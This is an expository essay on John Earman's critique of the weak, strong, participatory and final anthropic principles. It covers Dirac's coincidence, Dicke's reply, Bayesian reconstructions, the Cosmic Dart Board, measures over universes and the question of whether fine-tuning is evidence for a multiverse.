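# John Earman's "The SAP Also Rises" and the critique of anthropic principles

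## The weak anthropic principle as a rule for weighing evidence

Anthropic principles connect what the universe is like with the fact that it contains observers. The physicist Brandon Carter coined the name in September 1973, at a meeting in Cracow for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth (Helge Kragh, *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, 2010). In October 1987 John Earman, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, published a criticism of Carter's idea and its offshoots in *American Philosophical Quarterly* (volume 24, pages 307–317). Its title, *The SAP Also Rises: A Critical Examination of the Anthropic Principle*, plays on Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*, with SAP standing for "strong anthropic principle".

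Carter stated two principles in *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974), the printed version of his talk. The weak anthropic principle (WAP) is a warning to theorists to allow for the fact that our place in the cosmos is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". Ellis (2011) points out in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* that "place" here covers time as well as space. The strong anthropic principle (SAP) is that the universe as a whole, along with the constants of physics, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history. Later authors gave the name SAP to bolder claims.

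Two other terms recur throughout the debate. A selection effect is a bias in evidence caused by how someone gathered it. Fine-tuning is the apparent fact that slightly different constants or initial conditions would have ruled out life. Carter's example is the strong nuclear force, which is only just strong enough to hold atomic nuclei together; if it were rather weaker, hydrogen would be the only element. The word "tuning" does not imply a tuner, as the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush stresses in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles* (2003), and whether fine-tuning is evidence for anything is a separate question.

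In 1985 the physicist Heinz Pagels attacked anthropic reasoning as unscientific and sterile. The next year, the astronomer John Barrow and the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, a long, sympathetic survey. Martin Gardner, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, repeated Pagels's suspicion that the principle "is the closest that some atheists can get to God". Gardner called WAP a trivial tautology, comparable to marvelling that sandy beaches are so near the sea.

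Earman thought both camps were wrong. In his view, anthropic principles make good sense when used to weigh the evidence for cosmological theories, but they add nothing to the ordinary rules of evidence. He rejected their use to claim that humanity or consciousness has a leading part in the workings of the universe, because he found such claims either empty or badly founded speculation.

### Dirac's coincidence and Dicke's reply

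The first half of that verdict rests on one historical case, a numerical coincidence that had bothered some physicists since the 1930s. In Earman's notation it reads

$$\frac{c\,t_0}{a_0} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_G} \;\approx\; 10^{37}.$$

On the left, $t_0$ is the Hubble age, a rough age for the universe that astronomers calculate from its present rate of expansion, and $c$ is the speed of light. The Bohr radius, $a_0 = \hbar^2/m_e e^2$, is the size of a hydrogen atom, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by $2\pi$, and $m_e$ and $e$ are the electron's mass and charge. The left side is therefore the age of the universe in atomic units, or the number of atomic radii that light could have crossed since the beginning. On the right, $\alpha = e^2/\hbar c$ measures the strength of the electric force, and $\alpha_G = Gm_p^2/\hbar c$ measures the strength of gravity between two protons,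 where $G$ is Newton's constant and $m_p$ is the proton's mass.

The sums are short. A Hubble age of 14 billion years is $4.4\times10^{17}$ seconds, in which light travels $1.3\times10^{26}$ metres. Dividing by $a_0 = 5.3\times10^{-11}$ metres gives $2.5\times10^{36}$. For the other side, $\alpha$ is 1/137 and $\alpha_G$ is $5.9\times10^{-39}$, so the ratio is $1.2\times10^{36}$. Two numbers of thirty-seven digits, one from astronomy and one from the physics of particles, agree to within a factor of about two. (Earman rounds them up to $10^{37}$.)

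In *The Cosmological Constants*, a letter to *Nature*, Dirac (1937) used slightly different units and an age of two billion years, the estimate at the time, and found that both numbers came to about $10^{39}$. He refused to treat this as an accident. The ratio of the forces depends only on constants, while the age of the universe grows, so on the standard view the two numbers can match in only one era, and we would just happen to live in it. Dirac proposed that they always match. The ratio of the forces must then grow in proportion to time, which he explained by proposing that gravity weakens, with $G$ falling in proportion to $1/t$. He applied the same reasoning to a still larger number, about $10^{78}$, and concluded that the number of protons and neutrons in the universe increases as $t^2$.

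Robert Dicke, a physicist at Princeton, replied to Dirac in passing in the late 1950s and then in a short paper in 1961. Dirac had treated the present as a date picked at random from the history of the universe. Dicke objected that nobody could have made the comparison at a random date. "Carbon is required to make physicists", he wrote, and carbon comes from stars, which have to burn out before it can spread through space. So the universe cannot be much younger than the lifetime of a star. It cannot be much older either, because physicists also need warmth from stars that are still shining.

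That ties the date of any observation to the lifetime of stars, and the lifetime of stars depends on the same constants. As Kragh sets it out, Dicke's estimate for a star was

$$t_{\text{star}} \sim \frac{\hbar}{m_p c^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha_G}.$$

Putting the definitions of $a_0$ and $\alpha$ into Dirac's coincidence and solving for the age gives $t_0 \approx (\hbar/m_e c^2)(1/\alpha_G)$. This is Dicke's formula with the electron's mass in place of the proton's, so the two results differ by a factor of 1,836. Dicke's formula gives about four million years, which fits only the heaviest stars (the Sun will last about ten billion), while the coincidence gives about seven billion. But both contain the enormous factor $1/\alpha_G$, which was the puzzle, and Carter claimed agreement only "to within a few powers of ten".

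Dirac replied to Dicke in *Nature* that habitable planets could exist only for a limited period under Dicke's assumption, but could exist indefinitely under his own assumption. He saw no decisive argument either way and preferred the theory that allowed life to continue forever.

Earman compares Dicke's objection to a point about fishing. If a net lets through fish shorter than six inches, a catch with no fish below that length is poor evidence that the sea has none. Dicke's argument removes Dirac's only reason for thinking that gravity varies, but it does not prove that gravity is constant, just as a coarse net does not prove that there are small fish.

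### Earman's Bayesian reconstruction

Earman's own contribution is to restate the weak anthropic principle in terms of probability and to show that no special principle then remains. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two theories after some evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the theories' likelihoods. A theory's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

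Let $C$ be the fact that the coincidence holds now, $T_D$ Dirac's theory, and $T_{BB}$ the standard big bang theory with constant gravity. On Dirac's theory the coincidence always holds, so $\Pr(C|T_D)\approx 1$. On the standard theory it holds in one era only, so $\Pr(C|T_{BB})$ is small; call it 0.001, purely for illustration. If the theories start level, then

$$\Pr(T_D|C)=\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.001}\approx 0.999.$$

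Dirac seems to have won. Earman calls this analysis superficial, because it leaves out the net.

Carter (1983) offered one way to account for the selection effect in a second paper, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*. He distinguished the raw probabilities of a theory from probabilities that already take into account the conditions under which anyone could make the observation. His example is a barn that is losing wheat, perhaps to mice and perhaps to rats. The farmer sets a trap and catches a mouse. If the trap is too small for a rat, a mouse was the likely catch on either theory, and the farmer has learned nothing about which is to blame. Carter applied the same reasoning to life on other planets. The first habitable planet we examined was bound to be our own, and bound to have life on it, so finding life here is not evidence that life is common. In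 the case of Dirac, the condition is $L$, the proposition that life such as ours now exists. Given $L$, the coincidence has a probability close to 1 on both the standard theory and Dirac's, so the probability of Dirac's theory drops from 0.999 back to 0.5.

Earman accepts the result and thinks the special probabilities unnecessary. Bayesians already hold that one must judge a theory on one's total evidence, meaning everything one knows, and one of the things we know is that we exist. With $B$ for the background evidence, the likelihood of the total evidence on any theory $T$ splits into three factors:

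$$\Pr(C\,\&\,L\,\&\,B\,|\,T)=\Pr(C\,|\,L\,\&\,B\,\&\,T)\times\Pr(L\,|\,B\,\&\,T)\times\Pr(B\,|\,T).$$

Dicke's astrophysics makes the first factor close to 1 for both theories, and Earman assumes that the last is about equal for both. If the middle factor is also equal, the factors cancel and neither theory comes out ahead, just as in Carter's version. The derivation requires only the multiplication rule for probabilities and the practice of not discarding information, without mentioning an anthropic principle.

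Earman says anthropic arguments tend to neglect the middle factor, the probability that a theory gives to life. It is easy to overlook in Carter's notation, which absorbs it into the prior odds. Earman's example is the steady-state theory of Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, in which the universe expands forever without a beginning while new matter fills the gaps. A standard anthropic objection to this theory starts from another coincidence, that the Hubble time is about the age of a typical star. One would expect observers to find this after a big bang, but it is surprising in a steady-state universe, where the Hubble time could just as well have been far longer or far shorter than a star's life.

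Suppose, again only for illustration, that given life, the coincidence has probability 1 on the big bang theory and 0.01 on the steady-state theory. The steady-state theory then looks a hundred times worse. But Earman observes that a steady-state universe should contain many places fit for carbon-based life, while there is no such assurance for a typical big bang universe. If life has probability 0.9 on the steady-state theory and 0.009 on the big bang theory, the joint probability of life and the coincidence is $0.01\times0.9$ on the former and $1\times0.009$ on the latter. These are equal, so the objection to the steady-state theory disappears.

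Earman adds in a note that Tipler used the same point against the steady-state theory, arguing that if life is so likely in a steady-state universe, we ought to be overrun by aliens. Tipler believed that any advanced civilisation would fill its galaxy with self-copying robots, and a universe without a beginning would have allowed unlimited time for this. Earman does not pursue the argument, but his calculation can include it. The absence of aliens is part of the total evidence, so a theory that gains support by making life abundant may lose as much by making that absence improbable. Neither argument settled the fate of the steady-state theory, which, by Carter's account, had fallen out of favour by 1983 on other theoretical and observational grounds.

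Earman does not apply his warning to Dirac's case, where it causes trouble. The figure of 0.001 came from treating the present as a random date. On the standard theory, life like ours appears only while the coincidence holds, so the chance that a random date has life in it also cannot be more than 0.001. Dirac, however, said that on his theory habitable planets could last indefinitely. If that gives a random date in his universe an even chance of life, the total evidence favours him by at least 500 to 1, and Dicke's reply fails. The natural answer is to treat the present as a random date from among those with observers, not from the whole of history. That seems right, but it is an extra rule about how to reason from one's own position, and it does not follow from the multiplication rule. Nick Bostrom later complained that WAP is too weak for the uses cosmologists make of it, and he started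 from gaps of this kind.

### No explanation, and no special role for observers

Earman's first conclusion is that WAP, as Dicke and Carter used it, is a corollary of a truism about evidence and explains nothing. He is responding to the philosopher George Gale, who wrote in *Scientific American* in 1981 that Dicke used the present existence of human beings to explain a fact about the past, the age of the universe. Such an explanation would be teleological, or nearly so. Earman replies that Dicke at most explained away the surprise one might naively have felt on finding the coincidence, and did not explain the coincidence itself.

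Carter had invited the confusion by writing in 1974 that a prediction from the weak principle can amount to "a complete physical explanation". (Earman's quotation drops the word "physical".) Even Kragh, writing as a historian, says that Dicke in a sense explained the past from the present. Roush agrees with Earman and states more exactly that Dicke explained why anyone who used Dirac's method would probably get Dirac's result, whether or not Dirac's theory was true. This is a fact about the method and does not explain why the constants have their values or why the universe is as old as it is. Roush compares a related case to a flagpole: you can work out the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but that length is not the reason the pole is that tall.

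The second conclusion is that mind plays no part in the selection. Carter had presented his principle as a corrective to an exaggerated respect for Copernicus, whose lesson that we must not assume a central position had hardened into a dogma that our position cannot be special in any way. Earman grants that this is a nice flourish but thinks it is misleading. In the calculation, $L$ fixes the date because carbon requires stars that have died and warmth requires stars that are still burning. The date would be the same if $L$ were replaced with the proposition that there are stars with planets on which carbon chemistry goes on, but no life anywhere.

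Making $L$ more general would not help either. If life of some other chemistry could arise in a big bang universe at quite different dates, then we can infer little about the date from the fact that there is life, or consciousness. Carter addressed this point in 1983, when critics objected that exotic creatures might not need stars. He replied that we know *we* depend on a star and a planet, and that we should allow for this fact however many other creatures there may be. His answer is sound, and it supports Earman because it relies entirely on our chemistry.

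Without observers, nobody could ask the question, but Earman replies that the same is true in any science. Roush thinks this too dismissive. On Roush's reading, Copernicus noticed that our position on the Earth creates a selection effect. The heavens would seem to turn whether they moved or we did, so their apparent motion could not settle the matter. Copernicus saw this by thinking carefully about the observer's situation, and applying WAP requires the same kind of thinking. To the old joke that the universe is equally well suited to cockroaches, Roush replies that cockroaches do not do physics. The evidence that may be biased is ours, so we need to check our own circumstances. This is a fair defence of Carter's appeal to Copernicus, but it leaves Earman's main point standing. Observers matter here because they collected the data, which does not give them a part in how the universe works.

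### The charge of tautology

WAP is so modest that it may be empty. Gardner said it was, Carter himself called its practical upshot "almost tautological", and Earman writes that it is hard to find anything stronger than a tautology in the usual statements of it. Roush objects that Carter's principle is false rather than tautological. Carter had said that the requirements of our own existence must limit what we can expect to see. Although we have to be alive to look, we can see places and times in which we could not live. Because light takes time to travel, astronomers routinely see parts of the universe as they were billions of years before anyone could have lived in them.

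The counterexample is good, but it does not quite answer Earman, because Roush and Earman are discussing different sentences. Roush's target is on the opening page of Carter's paper and is about what we can observe. The sentence Earman quotes comes two pages later and is about where we are. That we are somewhere we can exist is close to a tautology. But the first half of Carter's sentence instructs us to take account of that fact, and an instruction cannot be a tautology. Earman sees this as well, for he goes on to say that WAP is not a claim about the world, only a special case of a familiar rule for judging how evidence bears on theory.

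Roush repairs the weak anthropic principle (WAP) by stating explicitly that our evidence about the universe *may* be restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers. This is a caution about possible bias, which one has to check for case by case. Roush distinguishes it from what she calls the Trivial Anthropic Principle, that since human beings are actual they must be possible, which is a useless tautology. Much of the mockery of WAP, including most of Gardner's, is aimed at the trivial principle.

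Finding out whether the bias is there is not trivial either. Dicke had to know how long stars live and where carbon comes from before he could argue against Dirac. Ellis also replies to the critics that selection effects play a crucial role in science, and that working out what life requires of the constants is complex and useful. Earman agrees, and says the real content of the method is the ingenious physics that shows a probability such as $\Pr(C|L\,\&\,T_{BB})$ to be close to 1.

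The word "may" also leaves open that the bias can be removed, which would be impossible if it were a matter of logic. On Roush's version, Dirac's evidence was biased only because he had examined a single era, the one in which people live, and a different method might have reached other eras. Dirac recognized this, and Roush notes that in his 1961 answer to Dicke he proposed a way to measure what the numbers had been at other times.

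## The strong, participatory and final principles

Carter's strong principle requires only that the universe admit observers at some stage. Earman sets it beside three later statements that go by the same name. Tipler wrote in 1982 that "intelligent life must evolve somewhere in any physically realistic universe", and Barrow wrote in 1983 that the universe "must contain life". In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler moved back towards Carter, requiring that the universe have properties that "allow life to develop" at some stage in its history.

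Carter's wording of the strong principle and the book's both permit a universe with our laws and constants in which, by bad luck, no molecule ever began to copy itself. Barrow's 1983 wording and Tipler's both rule it out, and Tipler's also requires intelligence in every realistic universe, not just ours.

The word "must" also causes trouble. If it means only that we can infer from our own existence that the universe allows observers, SAP is just the Trivial Anthropic Principle. Roush points out that if SAP is to explain the constants, the necessity has to be in the world and not just in our reasoning. Even then it explains very little. A universe that allows observers is nearly the same as a universe with constants close to ours, so the principle amounts to saying that the constants had to be about what they are. Roush compares this to learning that your father once survived because a roulette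 wheel stopped in the right place, and concluding that you were meant to be born.

### The Cosmic Dart Board

On Earman's reading, Carter meant the strong principle, like the weak one, to defend standard big bang cosmology by pointing to a selection effect. WAP handled Dirac's coincidence by picking out a date within one universe. Other oddities belong to the universe as a whole. It is isotropic (it looks much the same in every direction), and it expands at almost exactly the critical rate, which divides universes that expand forever from those that eventually collapse.

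Cosmologists measure how close the universe is to the critical rate with $\Omega$, its density divided by the density that would put it exactly on the dividing line. In the standard theory, any difference between $\Omega$ and 1 grows quickly. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield writes in *The Multiverse* that for $\Omega$ to be near 1 today, it can have differed from 1 by at most $10^{-16}$ one second after the big bang. Choosing a different date does not make this less odd, so a selection effect would have to select among whole universes.

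1. Let $W$ be the set of all universes that big bang theory allows, and let $\mu$ be a measure on it, which assigns a size to each set of universes and gives $W$ itself the size 1.
2. Let $T$ be the set of universes that share our near-critical expansion and our isotropy. $T$ is tiny, so $\mu(T)\approx 0$.
3. Let $C$ be the set of "cognizable" universes, those in which observers are possible.
4. Within $C$, universes like ours are the rule: $\mu(T|C)=\mu(T\cap C)/\mu(C)\approx 1$.
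5. As observers, we could only have found ourselves in $C$. The small size of $T$ is therefore no reason to be surprised, or to doubt the big bang theory.

Earman's first objection is that a measure is not yet a probability. He compares the case with tossing a coin forever, where $W$ is the set of all endless sequences of heads and tails. The sequences in which the proportion of heads does not converge to the coin's true chance have measure zero. This tells us what to expect because tossing an actual coin produces one of the sequences, but physics has no comparable process for universes. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) makes the related point that measure theory describes the sizes of sets, not whether a particular world is typical.

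Earman supplies the missing random process by imagining a Cosmic Dart Board. Each point on the board stands for one universe in $W$, and the area of each region equals the measure of the corresponding set. A Creator throws a dart at random and creates whichever universe it hits. The probability of getting a universe like ours is then $\mu(T)$, which is close to zero.

But the selection effect no longer helps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $C$ covers a millionth of the board, that 99 per cent of $C$ lies in $T$, and that no part of $T$ lies outside $C$. Then

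$$\mu(T)=\mu(T|C)\times\mu(C)=0.99\times10^{-6}.$$

If the dart lands in $C$, a universe like ours is almost certain. But the chance that it lands there is still one in a million, so the argument only moves the improbability from $T$ to $C$. To remove it, the Creator would have to aim at $C$, and Earman remarks that it would be simpler to aim directly at $T$. Either way, the explanation relies on something like the traditional argument from design.

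In Dirac's case, all the dates in a universe's history are real and observers exist at some of them, whereas the dart makes only one universe real. A fishing net can explain why a catch contains only long fish if the sea also contains short ones, but it cannot explain why the only fish in a sea is long.

Earman's alternative to the dart comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are equally real. On Lewis's view, "actual" refers to whichever world the speaker lives in, just as "now" refers to the time at which someone speaks. No Creator has to choose which world to make actual, so there is no unlikely choice to explain. Earman then poses a dilemma. Either the improbability of our universe becoming actual is not a problem, in which case we do not need an anthropic principle, or it is a problem, and a principle of selection cannot solve it.

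A defender of SAP could escape by making it a "reality principle", on which no universe can be actual unless it contains observers or at least makes them possible. The dart would then have to land in $C$. George Gale read Carter this way in 1981, but Carter rejected the reading in 1983. The defender would also need a reason to believe that reality works like this, and Earman finds a candidate only in quantum mechanics.

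### Observations as a random sample

Lewis's view leaves another question open. If all the universes in $W$ are real, why do we find ourselves in one of the rare ones? This is about the probability of observing something and not about the probability of its existing. Earman considers using $\mu$ for this purpose, so that our observations count as a random sample from $W$, and calls the idea "literally nonsensical". If the standard big bang theory is true, we live in one member of $W$ and make all our observations there. Nobody has drawn a sample from the others. (Nick Bostrom later answered this objection.)

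One reply is that we should reason from behind a "veil of ignorance". Before we look, we have no reason to think we live in one member of $W$ rather than another, so we should treat what we see as if it were a random draw. Earman answers that if ignorance creates the puzzle, we can solve it by removing the ignorance, and we don't need an anthropic principle to do that.

This is too quick, because pretending not to know the evidence is a normal part of Bayesian reasoning, and Earman did it himself with the steady-state theory. The veil is weak for a different reason. The big bang theory assigns no probabilities to the universes it allows, so they would have to come from our ignorance alone, which does not determine a unique measure.

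The other reply is that our universe is much bigger than we thought, perhaps a "superworld" with regions that resemble the various members of $W$. If the regions are like a random sample of $W$, very few have our expansion rate and isotropy, but nearly all the regions with observers do. Earman accepts that this would remove the puzzle. However, the reply then relies on WAP, applied to places and times in a larger universe instead of dates in a smaller one. It also abandons Carter's original purpose, because a superworld is not the standard big bang universe that he set out to defend.

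### Later work on measures over universes

Earman allowed his opponents their second premise, that some reasonable measure makes universes like ours very rare. Physicists have since found this hard to establish. The natural candidate is the Liouville measure, which physicists use to work out how likely a gas is to be in one condition or another. General relativity has a measure of the same kind. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, give four reasons why it does not yield probabilities for universes:

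- A gas settles into equilibrium, which is part of what justifies the measure, but the universe has not done so on large scales.
- The total measure is infinite even for the simplest universes, so the answer depends heavily on how one cuts the infinity down to size.
- For more realistic universes, the answer also depends on which details one leaves out and on what counts as "nearly homogeneous".
- In a universe where disorder increases, one cannot work backwards from the present to say which pasts were likely.

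Whole numbers illustrate the second problem. If you count in the usual order, half of them seem to be even. If you list two odd numbers for each even one, the proportion of even numbers falls to a third, although the list still contains every whole number. *Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe* (2022) notes that most probabilities drawn from the measure on simple universes are ambiguous for the same reason. The exceptions are sets of finite measure, which get probability 0, and sets that leave out only a finite measure, which get probability 1.

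Near-critical expansion may not even be rare. *A Measure on a Subspace of FRW Solutions and "The Flatness Problem"* (1994) calculated a measure for a restricted class of universes and found that it grows without limit as $\Omega$ approaches 1. A value close to 1 is surprising only if one assumes that the possible values are spread fairly evenly around it.

*Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) examines the physicist Roger Penrose's version of the dart board, in which a blind Creator picks the universe's initial conditions with odds given by the Liouville measure. It concludes that the only defensible reason for choosing this measure over its rivals is that it stays the same over time. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025) argues that cosmology has no natural measure with this property. The paper treats universes that differ only in overall scale as physically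 identical, and the measures that respect this equivalence change over time.

These results do not weaken Earman's argument, which was only about what would follow *if* universes like ours were improbable. They make the first half of his dilemma more attractive. Nobody has shown that the expansion rate or the isotropy of our universe was improbable in a sense that would require an anthropic explanation.

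### The physical ensembles

The superworld reply would still work if there were good reason to believe in a superworld. Roush distinguishes bare hypotheses that many universes exist from physical hypotheses about how they came about, and thinks only the physical kind could explain fine-tuning by the standards of physics. Earman had examined four physical proposals.

The physicist John Wheeler imagined a universe that goes through an endless series of expansions and collapses, with a different expansion rate and degree of isotropy each time. Earman objects that a cycle that expands too fast will never collapse, which ends the series. If each cycle had a one in ten chance of doing this, the series would last ten cycles on average. More basically, he objects that in general relativity each collapse ends in a singularity, where the theory breaks down and no path can be followed through, so the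 cycles might as well be separate possible worlds. Quantum effects might let the universe bounce instead, but in 1987 that was "pure speculation".

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that we would normally expect to exclude each other. In the textbook account, a superposition changes smoothly until someone makes a measurement, and then collapses into one of the possible results. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that it never collapses. In the popular "many worlds" version of his idea, the world splits and every possible result happens in some branch.

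Supporters of anthropic reasoning argued that cosmology requires Everett's view, since there is no observer outside the universe to collapse its wave function. Earman replies that the textbook account requires only that the smooth law fail to describe the observer and the object together, so the observer need not be spatially outside the universe. He also complains that nobody had said what makes the world split, or where and when. Even if the branches did match the members of $W$, why they had just the right probabilities would remain unexplained.

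The complaint about where and when is now somewhat weaker. Butterfield describes how modern followers of Everett define worlds by decoherence, the rapid process in which a large object's interaction with its surroundings stops its alternative states from interfering with one another. But this does not provide the ensemble that fine-tuning arguments need. Roush points out that Everett's branches differ in the results of measurements, and there is no particular reason for them to differ in the constants of nature.

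**Ellis's chaotic universe.** In 1979 George Ellis described an infinite universe with regions of every sort, including expanding and contracting ones, smooth and irregular ones. Earman grants that general relativity allows such a universe, but objects that Ellis built the model to make an anthropic account of smoothness possible and gave no independent evidence for it. The model also could not account for the physical constants, because general relativity offers no plausible way to join regions in which gravity has different strengths.

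There is also a mathematical snag. If $N$ regions are a random sample of $W$, the chance that at least one of them belongs to $T$ is

$$1-(1-\mu(T))^N.$$

If $\mu(T)$ is one in a million, this chance is about 0.99995 with ten million regions, and in an infinite universe such regions occur infinitely often. But if $\mu(T)$ is zero, the chance is also zero however many regions there are, and no selection effect can help. How serious this problem is depends on how one defines $T$. Astronomers can only show that the universe is isotropic to within some margin of error, and if the definition of $T$ allows for such a margin, its measure will often be above zero.

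Earman thought that the best hope for anthropic theorists was physicist Andrei Linde's work on inflation, the theory that the very early universe briefly expanded extremely rapidly. In Linde's 1984 version, a field that helps fix the properties of particles began with different values in different places. Inflation then expanded each place into a "mini-universe" larger than everything we can now see, with its own kinds of particles and perhaps its own number of visible dimensions. Earman wrote that anthropic theorists would have the variety of universes they wanted *if* science found convincing independent evidence for this theory and the particle physics behind it.

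But inflation also weakens the case for SAP. It pushes $\Omega$ towards 1 from a wide range of starting points, much as a patch of a balloon gets flatter when you blow the balloon up, and it helps explain isotropy in a similar way. If inflation happened, the features that defined $T$ no longer need a selection effect to explain them, which leaves only the constants for anthropic reasoning to explain.

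Earman's condition has been met in part for inflation, for which the evidence is much better than it was in 1987, but not for the multiverse, which remains speculative. Kallosh and Linde (2025), in *On the Present Status of Inflationary Cosmology*, list ten predictions that observations have confirmed, including that space is flat to within about one per cent. Many versions of inflation keep producing new regions forever, but nobody knows which version is right. Turner (2025), in *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM*, therefore calls the multiverse an "apparent prediction" of an incomplete theory, which a complete one might not make. Even if the multiverse exists, there is still no agreed way to assign probabilities to its regions, a problem that *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) describes as not fully solved.

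### The participatory principle

In 1977 Wheeler asked whether the universe can come into being only through "observership". He declined to argue for the idea, calling it "too frail a reed to stand either advocacy or criticism". Barrow and Tipler turned it into the participatory anthropic principle (PAP), according to which observers are necessary to bring the universe into being.

The idea comes from the puzzle about measurement. Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a closed box with a device that kills it if a certain quantum event occurs. Quantum mechanics seems to imply that the cat is in a superposition of alive and dead until someone looks. But the observer is also a physical system, and should join the superposition until someone else looks at them. Gardner explains in The New York Review of Books that the physicist Eugene Wigner stopped this regress by supposing that a conscious mind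 causes the collapse. Fritz London and Edmond Bauer had given consciousness a similar role in 1939. It is then unclear which minds can cause collapse. Einstein could not believe that the moon's reality depends on a mouse looking at it, and Gardner asks why a bee would not be enough if a mouse is.

Earman argues that PAP would not follow even if consciousness did cause collapse. Collapse changes the state of something that already exists. Without observers, certain changes would never happen in the world, but there would still be a world. Nor does collapse make the world more definite overall. Take an electron whose spin is definitely "up" along a vertical axis. Its spin along a horizontal axis is then a superposition of the two possible results:

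$$|\!\uparrow_z\rangle=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(|\!\uparrow_x\rangle+|\!\downarrow_x\rangle\right).$$

Measuring the electron's horizontal spin gives that spin a definite value but makes the vertical spin indefinite, so the electron is no more real than before.

He also accuses anthropic theorists of double dealing. They use Everett's theory when they want many universes and collapse when they want observers to create the world, although the point of Everett's theory is that there is no collapse. The charge is fair against anyone who holds both views. It does not apply to Wheeler, who by Gardner's account had withdrawn his support for many worlds, but Wheeler's version still faces the objection about existence.

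### The final principle

The final anthropic principle (FAP), also from Barrow and Tipler, says that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has, will never die out. They imagined self-copying robots, like those in Tipler's argument about aliens, spreading life through the whole cosmos. Gardner renamed the idea the "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle".

Earman credits the final anthropic principle with being testable. If life is to last forever, physics has to allow it, and Barrow and Tipler worked out restrictions on the masses of elementary particles that their version of the principle would require. Failing these tests would refute the principle, but passing them would support only the claim that life *will* never die out, not that it *must* never die out.

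Bayes' theorem makes the point more exact. Suppose that some result $E$ about particle masses has to hold if life is to last forever. It then has probability 1 whether life lasts by necessity or merely happens to last:

$$\Pr(E\,|\,\text{must last})=\Pr(E\,|\,\text{happens to last})=1.$$

Finding $E$ can make both hypotheses more probable, but it leaves the odds between them exactly where they were.

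Barrow and Tipler tried to bridge the gap with a different argument. If life dies out before it has had any large effect on the universe, they wrote, "it is hard to see why it must have come into existence." Earman leaves readers to judge this. The argument depends on the assumptions that life had to arise, which is the boldest form of the strong principle, and that it had to arise for a purpose. Someone who thinks life arose by chance has no reason to accept either assumption.

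## Whether fine-tuning is evidence for many universes

In 1973 the cosmologists C. B. Collins and Stephen Hawking asked why the universe is isotropic and answered "Because we are here". Taken literally, this means we are responsible for conditions billions of years before our birth, and the philosopher William Lane Craig calls it "simply irresponsible" in *The Teleological Argument and the Anthropic Principle* (1990). Earman reads Collins and Hawking more charitably, as arguing that life needs galaxies, that galaxies form only in universes that become isotropic, and that many universes exist, so it is not surprising that we see an isotropic one. He objects to a popular version of the argument that leaves out the many universes and holds that a feature of the cosmos needs no explanation once we learn that life depends on it.

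Earman answers with the story of Harry, whose car skids on a wet road, jumps the guard rail and starts to fall towards rocks 100 feet below. Harry wakes up between clean sheets with no broken bones. He should not be surprised that he fails to observe his own mangled body, because he could not observe anything if he were dead. But he can reasonably be surprised that he is alive. The philosopher John Leslie, the main defender of the argument from fine-tuning to many universes, had a similar example, which Craig retells. If a hundred trained marksmen fired at you and all of them missed, you would still want to know why.

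### Are the constants puzzling?

Earman doubts that fine-tuning should puzzle us. He treats initial conditions and constants separately. He counts the near-critical expansion rate among the initial conditions and regards it as a sign that the standard theory lacks robustness, since that theory leads to a universe like ours only from a very narrow range of starting points. He sees the remedy as a better theory, such as inflation.

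However, inflation may not remove the need for a multiverse. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, the second chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) notes that inflation seems to need some fine-tuning of its own, and that the versions that might avoid this do so by introducing many universes.

Earman recommends mild satire as a response to claims that the constants are fine-tuned, such as a story about mud worms who discover that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently, and who marvel at their luck. But worms adapt to mud, and if mud had been a little different, other worms would have evolved to suit it, whereas nothing could evolve to suit a universe that contained only thin hydrogen gas. The satire is therefore fair only where the supposed fine-tuning suits one kind of creature and some other kind would have done as well. Leslie concedes in *Anthropic Explanations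 in Cosmology* (1986) that some items on the long list of examples of fine-tuning are no doubt mistakes, and that basic physics may dictate others.

Earman also suggests that a deeper theory might let physicists calculate the constants from first principles. Bostrom agrees that this could happen, and says that our universe would then arguably not be fine-tuned, since its constants could not have been different. Physicists already have a reason to look for such a theory, because current physics has about twenty adjustable numbers and simpler theories are better. That reason would apply just as strongly if life did not depend on those numbers.

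In the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), 33 per cent of the physicists who answered thought the constants are brute facts or need no further explanation, 24 per cent chose anthropic selection in a multiverse, and 9 per cent thought the constants have their values by necessity. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) reviews the arguments of philosophers who agree with the largest group, and concludes that they have weakened various fine-tuning arguments without showing that fine-tuning needs no explanation.

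### From puzzlement to other universes

Earman's central claim is that even if puzzlement over fine-tuning is fair, it is not evidence for a multiverse. He accepts that a multiverse could "explain" fine-tuning, but only in the sense of removing a presumption that caused the puzzlement, that ours is the only universe. Inferring a multiverse from this would require the rule that if P puzzles me, and would not puzzle me unless I presumed Q, then Q is probably false. Earman calls this "not a very appealing rule of inference". The puzzlement justifies only looking into Q.

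The rule sometimes gives the right answer. If your neighbour's windows are dark at eight in the evening, and this puzzles you because you presume she is at home, you may well conclude that she is out. But you can conclude this because you know that she often goes out and that she turns off the lights when she does. Someone who knew neither thing would have to knock to find out. Earman thinks we are in the same position as that person when it comes to other universes.

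In a note, Earman considers an argument for many universes that starts from improbability instead of puzzlement. He doubts that the constants have any objective chance of taking particular values, unless there is something like the Cosmic Dart Board. Even if they did, an improbable result would not be a reason to think that the experiment had been repeated many times. He calls this mistake the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy, a name he credits to the philosopher Ian Hacking.

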